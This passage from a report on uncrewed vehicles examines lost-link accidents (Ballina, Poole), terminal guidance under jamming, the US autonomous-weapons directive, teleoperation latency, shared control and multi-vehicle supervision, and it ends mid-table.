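The designer also has to decide how long the vehicle waits before responding to a lost link. Brief interruptions are common, so a vehicle that reacted to every one would keep abandoning its work, but waiting too long leaves it operating with nobody in charge. The designer also needs a rule for when the link returns, as the MQ-9A crew at Kanoya found when control went back to a throttle at idle.

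### Ballina: a home position 1,200 kilometres away

On 27 September 2016, a pilot was testing a Vapor 55, a 25-kilogram unmanned helicopter, at a beach in Ballina, New South Wales. The pilot flew it by joystick, with a laptop as the ground station. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), the data link failed after about seven minutes of manual flight, at 124 feet. Thirty seconds later, the helicopter switched to "home" mode and set off for its programmed home position. It did not respond to the joystick. The pilot lost sight of it, and an extensive search did not find it.

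The home position was in the Coral Sea Islands, about 1,200 kilometres to the north. The helicopter could stay in the air for an hour at most.

The mistake came from how the pilot had loaded the map. The pilot set the location of the ground station's satellite picture of the beach by marking two opposite corners and entering a latitude and longitude for each. The north-western corner was right, but the south-eastern corner had a latitude in the northern hemisphere, which was the ground station's default setting.

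Ballina is nearly 29 degrees south of the equator. If the pilot entered the right number but the wrong hemisphere for the bottom edge of the picture, the software would have treated the picture as covering about 6,400 kilometres, from 29 degrees south at the top to 29 degrees north at the bottom. The pilot then placed the home position and the waypoints by dragging icons onto this picture. An icon a fifth of the way down would have a latitude of about 17 degrees south, which matches the home position investigators found. Four of the waypoints were north of the equator.

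None of this affected the flight while the pilot was steering, because the helicopter got its start position correctly from its own GPS and the pilot never started the automatic mission that would have used the waypoints. The pilot said that both they and an observer checked the latitude, longitude and height of every waypoint before take-off. A "flight plan" tab on the ground station showed the total distance of the mission, which would have looked absurd, but the operating company's checks did not include that tab. The manufacturer's checklist included verifying the home waypoint for lost communications, but according to the operating company, the manual did not explain how to do this.

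The pilot could perhaps still have saved the helicopter. In home mode, the software ignores the joystick unless the pilot first gives a "manual" command through the laptop, whereas in Toulouse moving the joystick was enough to take back control of the robot. The manufacturer told investigators that the pilot should have used "hold" or "manual". The pilot reported trying "hold" without success, but the ground station had no record of it. The station kept recording the helicopter's mode and position after the link loss, so it was apparently still receiving some data. It is unclear whether a command could have reached the helicopter.

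ATSB's account of the flight gives the wait as 30 seconds, but its section on link loss gives 10 seconds for a helicopter in automatic mode and 2 seconds for one in manual mode, and applies the 2 seconds to this flight. A shorter wait in manual mode is reasonable, because the helicopter has no route to follow when the pilot's commands stop. The length of the wait did not affect where the helicopter then went, and it would have flown north even with a perfect link if the pilot had pressed "home".

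After the accident, the manufacturer reviewed its training on verifying coordinates and shared the case with its trainers. The operating company added checks of data entry and flight plans to its pre-launch checklist, briefed its pilots and looked into fitting trackers to its aircraft. It also added nearby broadcasting vans to its risk assessment, because a television crew had been working about 30 metres from the ground station. Investigators never found out why the link failed. The television crew's equipment used a satellite connection and should not have interfered with the link.

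All of these measures rely on people taking more care, and if the pilot's account is right, two people had already checked the waypoints. The software had enough information to find the error. It had the helicopter's GPS position, and comparing the distance home with the helicopter's endurance would have shown that home was out of reach. A ground station could block takeoff when home is out of reach. The manufacturer decided against changing the default hemisphere because it thought this could cause problems with pre-flight checks. That may be right, since people have less reason to check a default that is usually correct, but that objection hardly applies to a distance check.

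### Poole: a drone that could not fly home

A correct home position is not enough if the aircraft cannot reach it. On 19 November 2020, police in Poole, England, were flying a DJI Matrice M210, a six-kilogram, four-rotor drone. The forecast wind at 400 feet was 24 mph, just under the manufacturer's limit of 27 mph. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), the report by Britain's air accident investigators, reconstructs the flight from the drone's data.

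| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 seconds | One of two batteries disconnects |
| 48 seconds | The drone calculates a wind of 22 mph and displays a warning to fly with caution |
| 1 min 11 s | The wind passes the 27 mph limit, and the same warning appears |
| 7 min 0 s | Return-to-home mode starts, 633 metres from the pilot, but the drone makes no progress |
| 8 min 28 s | The link fails at 806 metres, with the drone drifting away at 3 mph |
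| 10 min 5 s | With the remaining battery at 23%, the drone begins to land itself |
| 11 min 17 s | The motors stop after the drone has hit the wall of a house and come to rest on a balcony |

The disconnected battery was the main reason the drone could not get back. A drone of this kind flies forward by tilting, and a steeper tilt lets it fly faster. When the total charge appeared to fall from 97% to 48%, the software limited the tilt to about 15 degrees instead of the usual 25. The wind was mostly between 25 and 35 mph, with a peak of 39. With its normal tilt, the drone could have reached at least 35.8 mph, enough to make some headway.

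Neither the pilot nor the police force knew about the tilt limit, which was not in the user manual. The pilot's screen still showed the dead battery at 97%. The pilot switched to "sport mode", as suggested in the force's emergency procedure, expecting a top speed of 51 mph. The tilt limit still applied, and switching modes cancelled the return home, which the pilot could not restart.

A drone that loses its link would normally return home, but this one had already been trying to do that for almost a minute and a half, so losing the link only removed the pilot's chance to try something else. The drone drifted until its low battery triggered an automatic landing, by which time it was over houses. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB notes that the propellers could have seriously injured anyone on the balcony.

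The drone could estimate the wind from its ground speed, tilt and motor speeds. In principle, its software could have detected within minutes that it was losing ground and warned the pilot to land while there was still a link, so that the pilot could choose where. The AAIB recommended that DJI add a warning to land when the wind exceeds the limit, add a sound to safety messages, and explain the tilt limit in the manual. These measures would help a pilot act before the link fails but would not change what the drone does afterwards.

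A police force can also reduce the risk by keeping the drone closer. The Poole pilot had a limit of 500 metres, which the British aviation regulator normally accepted as within sight. At that range, an M210 looks about as big as a 0.4-millimetre mark on a page held at reading distance, too small to show which way it is facing. The AAIB asked the regulator to make clear that pilots must be able to land the drone from that distance without video or instrument readings. The force has since begun training its pilots to do this and replaced the M210 with a model that displays wind speed and has a clip to secure the batteries.

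Strong wind also exposed a fault in the return procedure of another drone, an Aeryon Skyranger, over Brixton, London, in January 2018. The drone could not hold its position, and its automatic attempt to return home and land triggered a software error that made it land elsewhere. The AAIB found that it lost its link during the descent, probably because a five-storey building blocked the signal, and that it then hit a tree.

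### Carrying on under jamming

Some aircraft can carry on without a link. In a report on a different accident, the ATSB describes a Stalker drone whose autopilot continues under its programmed instructions if contact with the ground station fails. For a survey or reconnaissance flight over empty country, that may be safer than an unplanned landing.

In Ukraine, a drone that abandoned its mission whenever it lost its link would often achieve nothing, because both armies routinely jam radio signals. Many of their attack drones are small and cheap, and a pilot steers each one using video from a camera in its nose. The link is most likely to fail near the target. As the drone descends, hills, trees and buildings block the signal, and troops often carry jammers to protect themselves and their vehicles. The pilot then loses the picture in the last seconds of the flight, when accurate steering matters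 most. Most of these drones are built for a single flight, so returning home would save little.

Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stage. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software tracks it in the camera image and steers towards it. This requires neither further input from the pilot nor satellite navigation, which the enemy can also jam. But smoke may hide the target, or a similar vehicle may pass in front of it, and the software may then follow the wrong object. Without a link, the pilot cannot correct the software or call off the attack.

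A cable is another way round jamming. Some drones unreel a thin optical fibre as they fly, and the fibre carries the video and commands. Jammers have no effect on it, so the pilot keeps control to the end. But the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break.

It is hard to measure how much terminal guidance improves a drone's chance of hitting its target. Success rates from developers or military units may count only the drones that reached the target area and locked on, not those that crashed or lost contact on the way. Crews may also save the better drones for clear weather or easier targets. A fair comparison would need similar crews, targets and jamming with and without the software, which armies at war can rarely arrange.

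Ground vehicles have an easier fallback than aircraft because they can stop where they are. Near the front line, though, a stationary robot is a target, and soldiers may have to retrieve it, exposing themselves to the danger it was meant to spare them. Crews therefore put much of their effort into keeping the link. They can relay the signal through a drone overhead, add a second radio or satellite terminal, or use a cable. A robot can also retrace its route until the signal returns. Carrying on without the link is harder for a ground robot than for a drone because it has to cross mud, craters and wreckage.

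### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules on weapons of this kind are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which does not cover unarmed vehicles. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot or be able to recall every weapon.

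How closely officials must review a weapon depends on who selects its targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The definition includes terminal guidance towards a selected target, provided that the operator keeps control over the selection. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and it needs a second approval before it enters service. The directive exempts some categories, mainly systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision.

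An operator who marks a particular tank before the link fails has used a semi-autonomous weapon, even if nobody can contact the drone for the rest of its flight. If the drone loses sight of that tank and can choose another, it is an autonomous weapon. This is true even if the operator gave it a type of target in advance, because the Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a model of tank.

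The directive has no separate rule for lost communications, but several general ones apply. Weapons of both kinds must complete an attack within limits on time, area and other factors that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator, and a drone without a link can only end the attack. The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires realistic tests against an enemy's countermeasures. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but the directive states that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

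The directive is less clear about supervised defensive weapons. They are exempt from the senior review partly because an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. Some of them protect remotely piloted or autonomous vessels with nobody on board, so a lost link would remove the supervision that helped justify the exemption. The general duty to limit the consequences of failure would still apply, but the directive leaves designers and reviewers to decide what the weapon should do next.

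The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, addresses notification of these waivers.

### Changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Defense Department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the yearly reviews are meant to keep up with AI. The update was due by 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

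According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum also covers the company that supplies the software, which the directive barely addresses. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order to ensure that no outside party can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that US forces depend on.

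A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what safeguards there would be if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Pentagon is under pressure to move quickly. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it wants a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by October 2027.

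Senators have also proposed putting more detailed requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The department would also have to record failures and near misses.

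Such a rule would need to specify what happens under jamming, because an operator cannot take manual control of a drone once the link is lost. A strict reading could rule out radio-controlled drones with terminal guidance, even those that fall into the less restricted category today. The requirement could also mean only that the mechanism has to work while the link is working. In its draft, the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which makes the strict reading unlikely.

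### Should a weapon continue?

The military case for continuing is that if a weapon always turned back when it lost its link, the enemy could protect a target by jamming the link. The operator has already looked at the target and decided to attack it, and terminal guidance only carries out that decision. Soldiers already use weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells.

The comparison with a shell is fairly good when the software flies for a few seconds, but it weakens as the flight gets longer. After the operator last sees the area, a vehicle there may pick up wounded soldiers, or civilians may walk in. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If nobody is watching, no person can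 notice this in time. A drone may also mistake one vehicle for another and steer accurately into the wrong one, whereas a shell goes roughly where the gunner aimed it.

Some opponents object to more than these errors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, nongovernmental organisations have called on ethical grounds for lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned. A common argument is that a person should make each decision to kill and answer for it. This argument is strong against a drone that searches for its own targets, but weaker against one that can attack only the tank its pilot chose. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because the same camera and computer may support both, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the categories.

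A short time limit and a small permitted area would keep a drone's actions closer to what its operator intended. If the drone lost its target or reached either limit, it would have to give up the attack. But those limits depend on accurate data. An error like the one at Ballina could put the permitted area in the wrong place, and nobody could correct it once the link was lost.

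## What delay does to remote control

Even a radio link that never fails has some latency, which makes the vehicle harder to control.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an operator is driving a car remotely at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road. The system adds a 0.35-second delay to the operator's 1-second reaction time. The table splits the 0.35 seconds into stages, using invented but plausible figures.

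| Stage | Time (seconds) | Distance travelled (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| The camera captures a frame | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| The car's computer encodes (compresses) the video | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| The network carries the video to the operator | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| The operator's computer decodes and displays it | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| The operator reacts | 1.00 | 15 |
| The network carries the command to the car | 0.04 | 0.6 |
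| The actuator applies the brakes | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Total | 1.35 | 20.25 |

At 54 km/h, a remotely driven car travels about 20 metres before it begins to slow. The system delay accounts for only about 5 of those metres. The car covers the rest during the operator's one-second reaction time, which a driver on board would also need. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car then takes another 19 metres to stop. Driving at 49 km/h instead would cancel out the extra 5 metres. In *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, Neumeier (2023) proposes software that suggests lower speeds as network latency rises.

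*Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash and colleagues, 2022) calls data communication the bottleneck. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites average 4G delays of 183 milliseconds (ms) for video and about 110 ms for commands, and 5G delays of 60 to 260 ms. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports delays of about 100 ms for signals to the vehicle and 300 ms for signals back, in tests over a real wireless network.

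A faster network would remove only part of the delay, though. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) measured 413 ms between an operator's steering input and its result on the screen of their driving simulator. The video system ran on a single workstation, and they had not yet added any network delay. A real vehicle's steering can also be slow. In a road test over 5G, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the network and steering system together could take up to 750 ms, and judged the vehicle safe to drive only below 20 km/h.

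### Why operators overcorrect

Delay makes steering harder than braking for a pedestrian. It affects braking only once, but each steering correction depends on the result of the last one. *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* (Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist, 2026) describes how people overshoot a target when they move a cursor on a delayed screen. They stop their hand when the cursor appears to reach the target, but the screen has not yet shown the last part of the movement, so the cursor carries on past it.

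Something similar happens when a vehicle drifts to the left. The operator steers right, sees no change and steers further right. By the time the picture shows a response, the vehicle is turning too sharply, and the operator has to steer back.

A simplified model shows when these swings become dangerous. Let *x* be the vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane, and suppose the operator steers it back at a speed proportional to the distance seen on the screen. If each correction takes effect τ seconds after the position it responds to, then

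d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

where *k* measures how strongly the operator corrects. With no delay, the vehicle returns smoothly to the middle. It overshoots if *k*τ is more than about 0.37, and its swings grow if *k*τ is more than about 1.57. For an operator with *k* = 2 per second, a delay of 0.35 seconds gives 0.7, so the vehicle overshoots but settles down. A delay of 0.8 seconds gives 1.6, and each swing is larger than the last.

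An operator can prevent this by correcting more gently, but the vehicle then takes longer to get back to the middle and has to go more slowly. The operator can also make a small movement, wait until the screen shows the result, and then make the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy prevents overcorrection because the operator never acts on an out-of-date picture, but it is slow. Waiting 0.7 seconds after each of ten adjustments adds 7 seconds to a task. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) cites earlier research which found that delays above 200 ms can lead people to drive this way.

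### How much delay drivers can tolerate

Several simulator experiments have tested how much delay people can cope with. The tasks in *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019) included parking and driving around pylons. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people steered a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. Musicant and colleagues used city streets with pedestrians, traffic lights and oncoming cars. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues chose situations in which a driverless car might need help, such as roadworks and a faulty railway crossing.

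| Experiment | People | Delays compared | Effect of longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier and colleagues, 2019 | 28 | 0, 150 and 300 ms | No significant effect at 150 ms; clearly worse driving at 300 ms, especially around pylons |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | 0 to 500 ms, in steps of 100 | Lower speed and larger steering errors, with the first significant step between 200 and 300 ms |
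| Musicant and colleagues, 2025 | 29 | 50 and 150 ms | No significant effect on task time, crashes or workload |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | About 500 and 700 ms | More frequent steering reversals; no significant effect on speed or crashes |

The results suggest that people cope well with a delay of about 150 ms and start to have difficulty somewhere between 200 and 300 ms. This range is approximate, partly because researchers count delay differently. Some report only the delay they added, while Trautmannsheimer and colleagues include their simulator's own 413 ms. Even their shortest delay therefore exceeded the 400 ms maximum that Chen and colleagues suggest, yet people could still drive, at average speeds of around 20 km/h. Kamtam and colleagues quote an estimate that timely control is nearly impossible above 700 ms. That may be true of fast driving, but it seems too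 strict for a vehicle moving at bicycle speed.

The effect of delay also depends on the difficulty of the task. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues note that even 300 ms was often tolerable in Neumeier's simpler or slower tasks. They also cite a 2006 experiment with unmanned ground vehicles, in which longer delays increased the time people needed but had no significant effect on how well they drove. People may slow down to stay accurate, so an experiment that measures only errors can miss the delay's effect on speed.

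None of these experiments shows that the shorter delays are safe. Musicant and colleagues recorded no crashes at 50 ms and three in each of two conditions at 150 ms, too few for a reliable comparison. In the Munich experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high with the longer delay, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest fall in crashes to a sevenfold rise. The drivers were also mostly young people from universities, not professional operators.

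Trautmannsheimer and colleagues argue that heart measurements reveal strain before driving gets worse. Their results table does not support this well, because it shows both heart rate and the time between beats rising with delay, when one should fall as the other rises. Their questionnaire is easier to interpret. People reported significantly more mental demand and effort with the longest delay and poorest video than in the best condition.

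### When the delay keeps changing

An operator can learn to allow for a constant delay, for example by starting each turn a little early. If the delay keeps changing, steering takes effect sooner on one bend than on the next, and the operator cannot easily tell whether an error came from bad timing or from the network. Beech and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which people drove better with a constant delay of 358 ms than with a varying one that averaged less than 100 ms.

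Their own experiment found no such difference. Forty people drove a simulated car in four weekly sessions. Half had a constant delay of 230 ms, and the other half had a delay that changed every 0.4 seconds to a random value between 130 and 330 ms. Both groups improved at the same rate and drove equally well.

Beech and colleagues suggest that the way the delay varies matters. Their delays always had the same average and spread, so drivers could learn to allow for the average. Some of the earlier experiments included occasional much longer delays, which are harder to anticipate. The drivers also cut corners, which probably meant they needed fewer steering corrections. The task was fairly forgiving, since the road was 16 metres wide and the computer held the speed at about 30 mph.

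When the researchers removed the delay, drivers in both groups strayed further from the middle of the road than they had before it began, by an average of 0.21 metres on the first drive. An operator who has got used to a slow link may therefore drive worse for a while after it improves.

Real mobile networks are less regular than the one in this simulator. Neumeier measured them while driving in Germany and concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much to rely on it at all times.

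### Averaging two commands

Since the vehicle has more recent information than the operator, a designer might let its software contribute to the steering. A common way to do this is to blend the two commands:

command = *a* × human command + (1 − *a*) × machine command

The operator's share of control is a number *a* between 0 and 1. The operator steers alone when *a* = 1 and the machine steers alone when *a* = 0, so *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching control between the two as a special case of blending.

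Blending works well if the two roughly agree. If the operator wants to turn 20 degrees left, the machine wants 12 degrees left and *a* is 0.5, the vehicle turns 16 degrees left. But suppose a fallen tree lies straight ahead. The operator chooses 20 degrees left (−20) and the machine chooses 20 degrees right (+20). Either would miss the tree, but the average is

0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0

and the vehicle drives straight into it. Giving the operator a larger share may not help. With *a* = 0.7 the result is 8 degrees left. If the vehicle must turn at least 15 degrees to clear the tree, every value of *a* between 0.125 and 0.875 leads to a collision.

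The problem arises whenever the safe choices lie on both sides of an unsafe one. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that combining two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) traces this to the formula, which is correct only if the operator and the machine each have a single preferred course, but there are often two good courses near an obstacle.

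A designer can add a collision guard, which ignores unsafe commands from the operator, but the guard can cause failures of its own. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a car trying to merge into heavy traffic. The car's software classifies every gap as unsafe, so the guard overrides the driver every time and the car never moves. Simply switching control between the driver and the software has risks too, because a driver who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel in alarm gets full control of a car that was doing fine.

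Delay makes blending worse because the operator and the autonomous system are responding to different moments. The operator's 20-degree turn may have been enough for the vehicle's position on the screen, but the vehicle is now closer to the tree and has to turn more sharply.

### An aircraft with a late pilot and an onboard controller

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait for a command. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) simulates an unmanned aircraft that meets other traffic while its pilot's commands arrive late. The aircraft has an onboard "detect-and-avoid" computer, which can spot another aircraft and steer away from it. A signal may take 0.2 to 10 seconds to reach the pilot and return. If the aircraft is flying at 55 metres per second and another approaches head-on at 100 metres per second, they get 775 metres closer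 in 5 seconds.

Taking over at once would be the simplest response for the onboard computer. Tabassum and Bai instead added software that decides how long the aircraft can afford to wait for its pilot:

1. Before the flight, the software calculates a "wait map", which gives an estimated safe waiting time for each combination of the two aircraft's relative positions and movements.
2. If no command has arrived during an encounter, the aircraft stays on course as long as the map allows at least 4 seconds and the software does not predict a loss of safe separation in the near future. Otherwise the onboard computer takes control.
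3. When a late command arrives, the software checks whether it is still safe, and carries it out if so.
4. If it is not, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn. If there is none, it tries the same plane (a right turn instead of a left, for example) and then any safe manoeuvre.

To decide when waiting is worthwhile, the software uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various possible situations with known probabilities. Taking evasive action scores 0. Waiting one second scores

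1 − min(1220/*h*, 122/*v*)

where *h* is the predicted horizontal distance at the closest point and *v* is the vertical distance, both in metres. If the aircraft would pass 2,440 metres apart at nearly the same height, waiting scores 0.5, so it is better than evading. At 610 metres horizontally and 61 vertically it scores −1, and the aircraft should evade. The waiting time on the map is the average time until safe separation is lost, weighted by the probability of each path. It is between 5 and 10 seconds in most situations. An average can conceal an unlikely but fast route to danger, which is a good reason for the second check in step 2.

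In step 4, which Tabassum and Bai call "blending", the software takes only the type of manoeuvre from the pilot and works out the details from the current situation. It does not average the pilot's choice with the onboard computer's, so if the pilot asks for a left turn and the computer selects a right, the aircraft turns one way or the other.

They ran 10,000 simulated encounters for each arrangement. The table compares two with delays that varied around an average of 5 seconds.

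| | Onboard computer takes over at once | Aircraft can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to give the onboard computer control because no command had arrived | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands that the onboard computer overrode | 7,564 | 0 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Estimated loss of safe separation, per flight hour | 2.36 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.81 × 10⁻⁷ |

None of the simulations produced a near mid-air collision. When the software had to replace an unsafe command, it matched both the plane and direction of the pilot's maneuver 84% of the time on average. The rest of the time, it matched only the plane.

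The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks. Tabassum and Bai classify both rates in the last row as "remote" under US Federal Aviation Administration categories. But they calculated each rate by dividing the share of sampled moments with too little separation by the total hours simulated, so simulating twice as many encounters would halve the apparent risk. The two rates can still be compared, and they suggest that waiting increased the time spent too close by about a fifth. The losses of separation were brief and mild by the measure they used.

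The simulations also cannot show whether it is worth waiting for a pilot. The simulated pilot was a computer model that chose manoeuvres with standard avoidance software, so it lacked the extra knowledge that might make a person's decision better. The aircraft strayed about the same distance from its route in both arrangements. The study shows that software can preserve the intentions of a pilot whose commands arrive late while slightly reducing separation, but a test with real pilots would be needed to show the benefit of waiting.

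### Showing the operator where the vehicle is now

A predictive display leaves the operator in control and is meant to compensate for the delay in the video. It estimates how far the vehicle has moved since the camera captured the image and draws the vehicle's likely position on the screen. For a car travelling at 15 metres per second with a delay of 0.35 seconds, that position is about 5 metres ahead of the one in the video.

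Predictive displays help most when the delay is long. Musicant and colleagues summarise a simulation in which a 500 ms delay reduced average speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. With a predictive display, speed fell by 9% and deviation rose by 60%, though there were only five runs in each condition. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) reports that a predictive display improved performance by 20% in a larger experiment, in which 57 people steered a real remote vehicle into a marked target with a 700 ms delay.

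At 150 ms, Musicant and colleagues found no overall benefit from the display. When turning left across traffic, drivers using it braked more than twice as hard as they did with a 50 ms delay and no display. The researchers suggest this is because the predicted position disappears when the car stops and reappears when it moves off, which may make the car seem further into the junction than the driver intended. Prakash and colleagues did find an improvement at delays of 70 to 150 ms, when five people drove a real vehicle at 10 km/h around bends and through lane changes. Predicting the vehicle's own position probably helps more with steering along a path than with deciding when to pull out.

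The main drawback of predictive displays is that the prediction can be wrong. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) explains that a display based on a model of the vehicle becomes less accurate on a slippery road or in a crosswind. A display that predicts from the vehicle's recent movements takes time to adjust to a change. Neither method shows a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the picture.

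Some researchers now use AI to generate the whole future image. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) notes that developers have typically built such systems for structured environments and have not tested how accurately they predict moving scenes under a delay. If the prediction is wrong, a convincing image of an empty road could be more dangerous than a delayed one that the operator knows is old.

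### Giving the vehicle a path or the right to brake

Delay matters less if the operator gives fewer commands that each cover more driving. An operator can mark points or draw a path for the vehicle to follow, much as a Global Hawk pilot sends the aircraft to a waypoint. If the path is 50 metres long and the vehicle drives at 5 metres per second, one command lasts 10 seconds, and receiving it 0.35 seconds late makes little difference. The vehicle's computer makes the steering corrections, using current sensor readings.

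The vehicle then needs sensors and software good enough to follow the path, and these may be inadequate in the same situation that made it ask for help. The operator also loses the fine control needed, for example, to squeeze past an obstacle that the software does not recognise. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini warn in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (2010) that automation can lead people to rely on it too much, lose track of the situation and get out of practice at manual control.

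A path can also become unsafe after the operator has approved it. The vehicle needs authority to act by itself when a hazard develops faster than a command can arrive. If the car in the first example could detect the pedestrian and start braking within 0.2 seconds, it would travel 3 metres instead of 20 before slowing. No display or faster network could save as much, because the car travels most of the 20 metres while the operator is reacting.

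In return, the operator gives up guaranteed control at the moment of danger. The vehicle may brake hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind may hit it. It may also act on a bad sensor reading, as Watchkeeper did when it pushed its nose down in flight. An operator with an override could cancel a false alarm, but that command would be delayed too. In the same example, the car would brake for more than a second before the operator could make it release the brakes.

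## One person supervising many vehicles

Global Hawk and Watchkeeper each need more than one person to operate a single aircraft. Armed forces and delivery companies want one person to supervise many vehicles, mainly to save on staff. That person cannot steer, because steering one vehicle means neglecting the others. The software has to do the driving or flying, and the operator instead has authority over goals, such as which area to search first.

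### How many vehicles one person can handle

A simple estimate starts from two quantities defined in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme. Neglect time is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend with it to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a vehicle can run for 120 seconds by itself and then needs 30 seconds of attention. After dealing with the first vehicle, the operator has time to deal with four others before the first needs help again, which makes five in all:

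120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

This assumes that the operator reaches every vehicle the moment it needs help. In practice a vehicle may stand still or circle for a while first, so a fuller version adds this waiting time:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the answer falls to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

Waiting time is the hardest of the three to measure in advance. Part of it is the time the operator takes to work out which vehicle to help next and what it has been doing. The rest is the time a vehicle spends queueing behind others, which grows with the size of the fleet and can't be measured by testing one vehicle.

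Even without waiting, five vehicles would be too many for most people, because each 150-second cycle would contain 150 seconds of work, leaving no time for anything else. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) cites research in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four vehicles would keep the operator busy 80% of the time and three would take 60%, so the maximum under this limit is also three.

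The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide to bad moments. Crandall and colleagues therefore replace it with a simulation built from records of real operators. It draws at random from those records of how vehicles performed with and without attention, how long operators took to switch between them, and which vehicle they chose next. The simulation still assumes that the vehicles are alike and work independently. If a storm or network failure affects them all, they will need help at the same time, and the average will be of little use to the designer.

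### Guiding an automated planner

An operator can handle more vehicles by giving instructions to the group instead of to each one. Cummings and colleagues at MIT tested this with four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to search for moving targets, track any that were hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones.

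The vehicles divided the work among themselves by auction. Each calculated how much a task would add to the value of its plan and bid that amount, and the highest bidder got the task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction took less than a second. Each vehicle also chose its own search path, but it looked only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. It could therefore keep searching nearby ground and miss a promising area further away.

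The operator could correct for this by marking an area on the map as a search task, which forced the vehicles to divide the work again. The operator also identified targets, approved every missile launch and had to approve each new plan before the vehicles carried it out. A comparison screen showed the current plan beside the proposed one, and the operator could request particular tasks and see whether the planner could fit them in. The operator could not steer a vehicle, and the software scheduled refuelling without the operator's approval.

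Thirty-one people took part. After about half an hour of training, each completed three ten-minute missions, with a prompt to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, another operator ran 27 missions, accepting every plan immediately and never adding a search task.

| Part of the mission | People who guided the planner, compared with the operator who always agreed |
|---|---|
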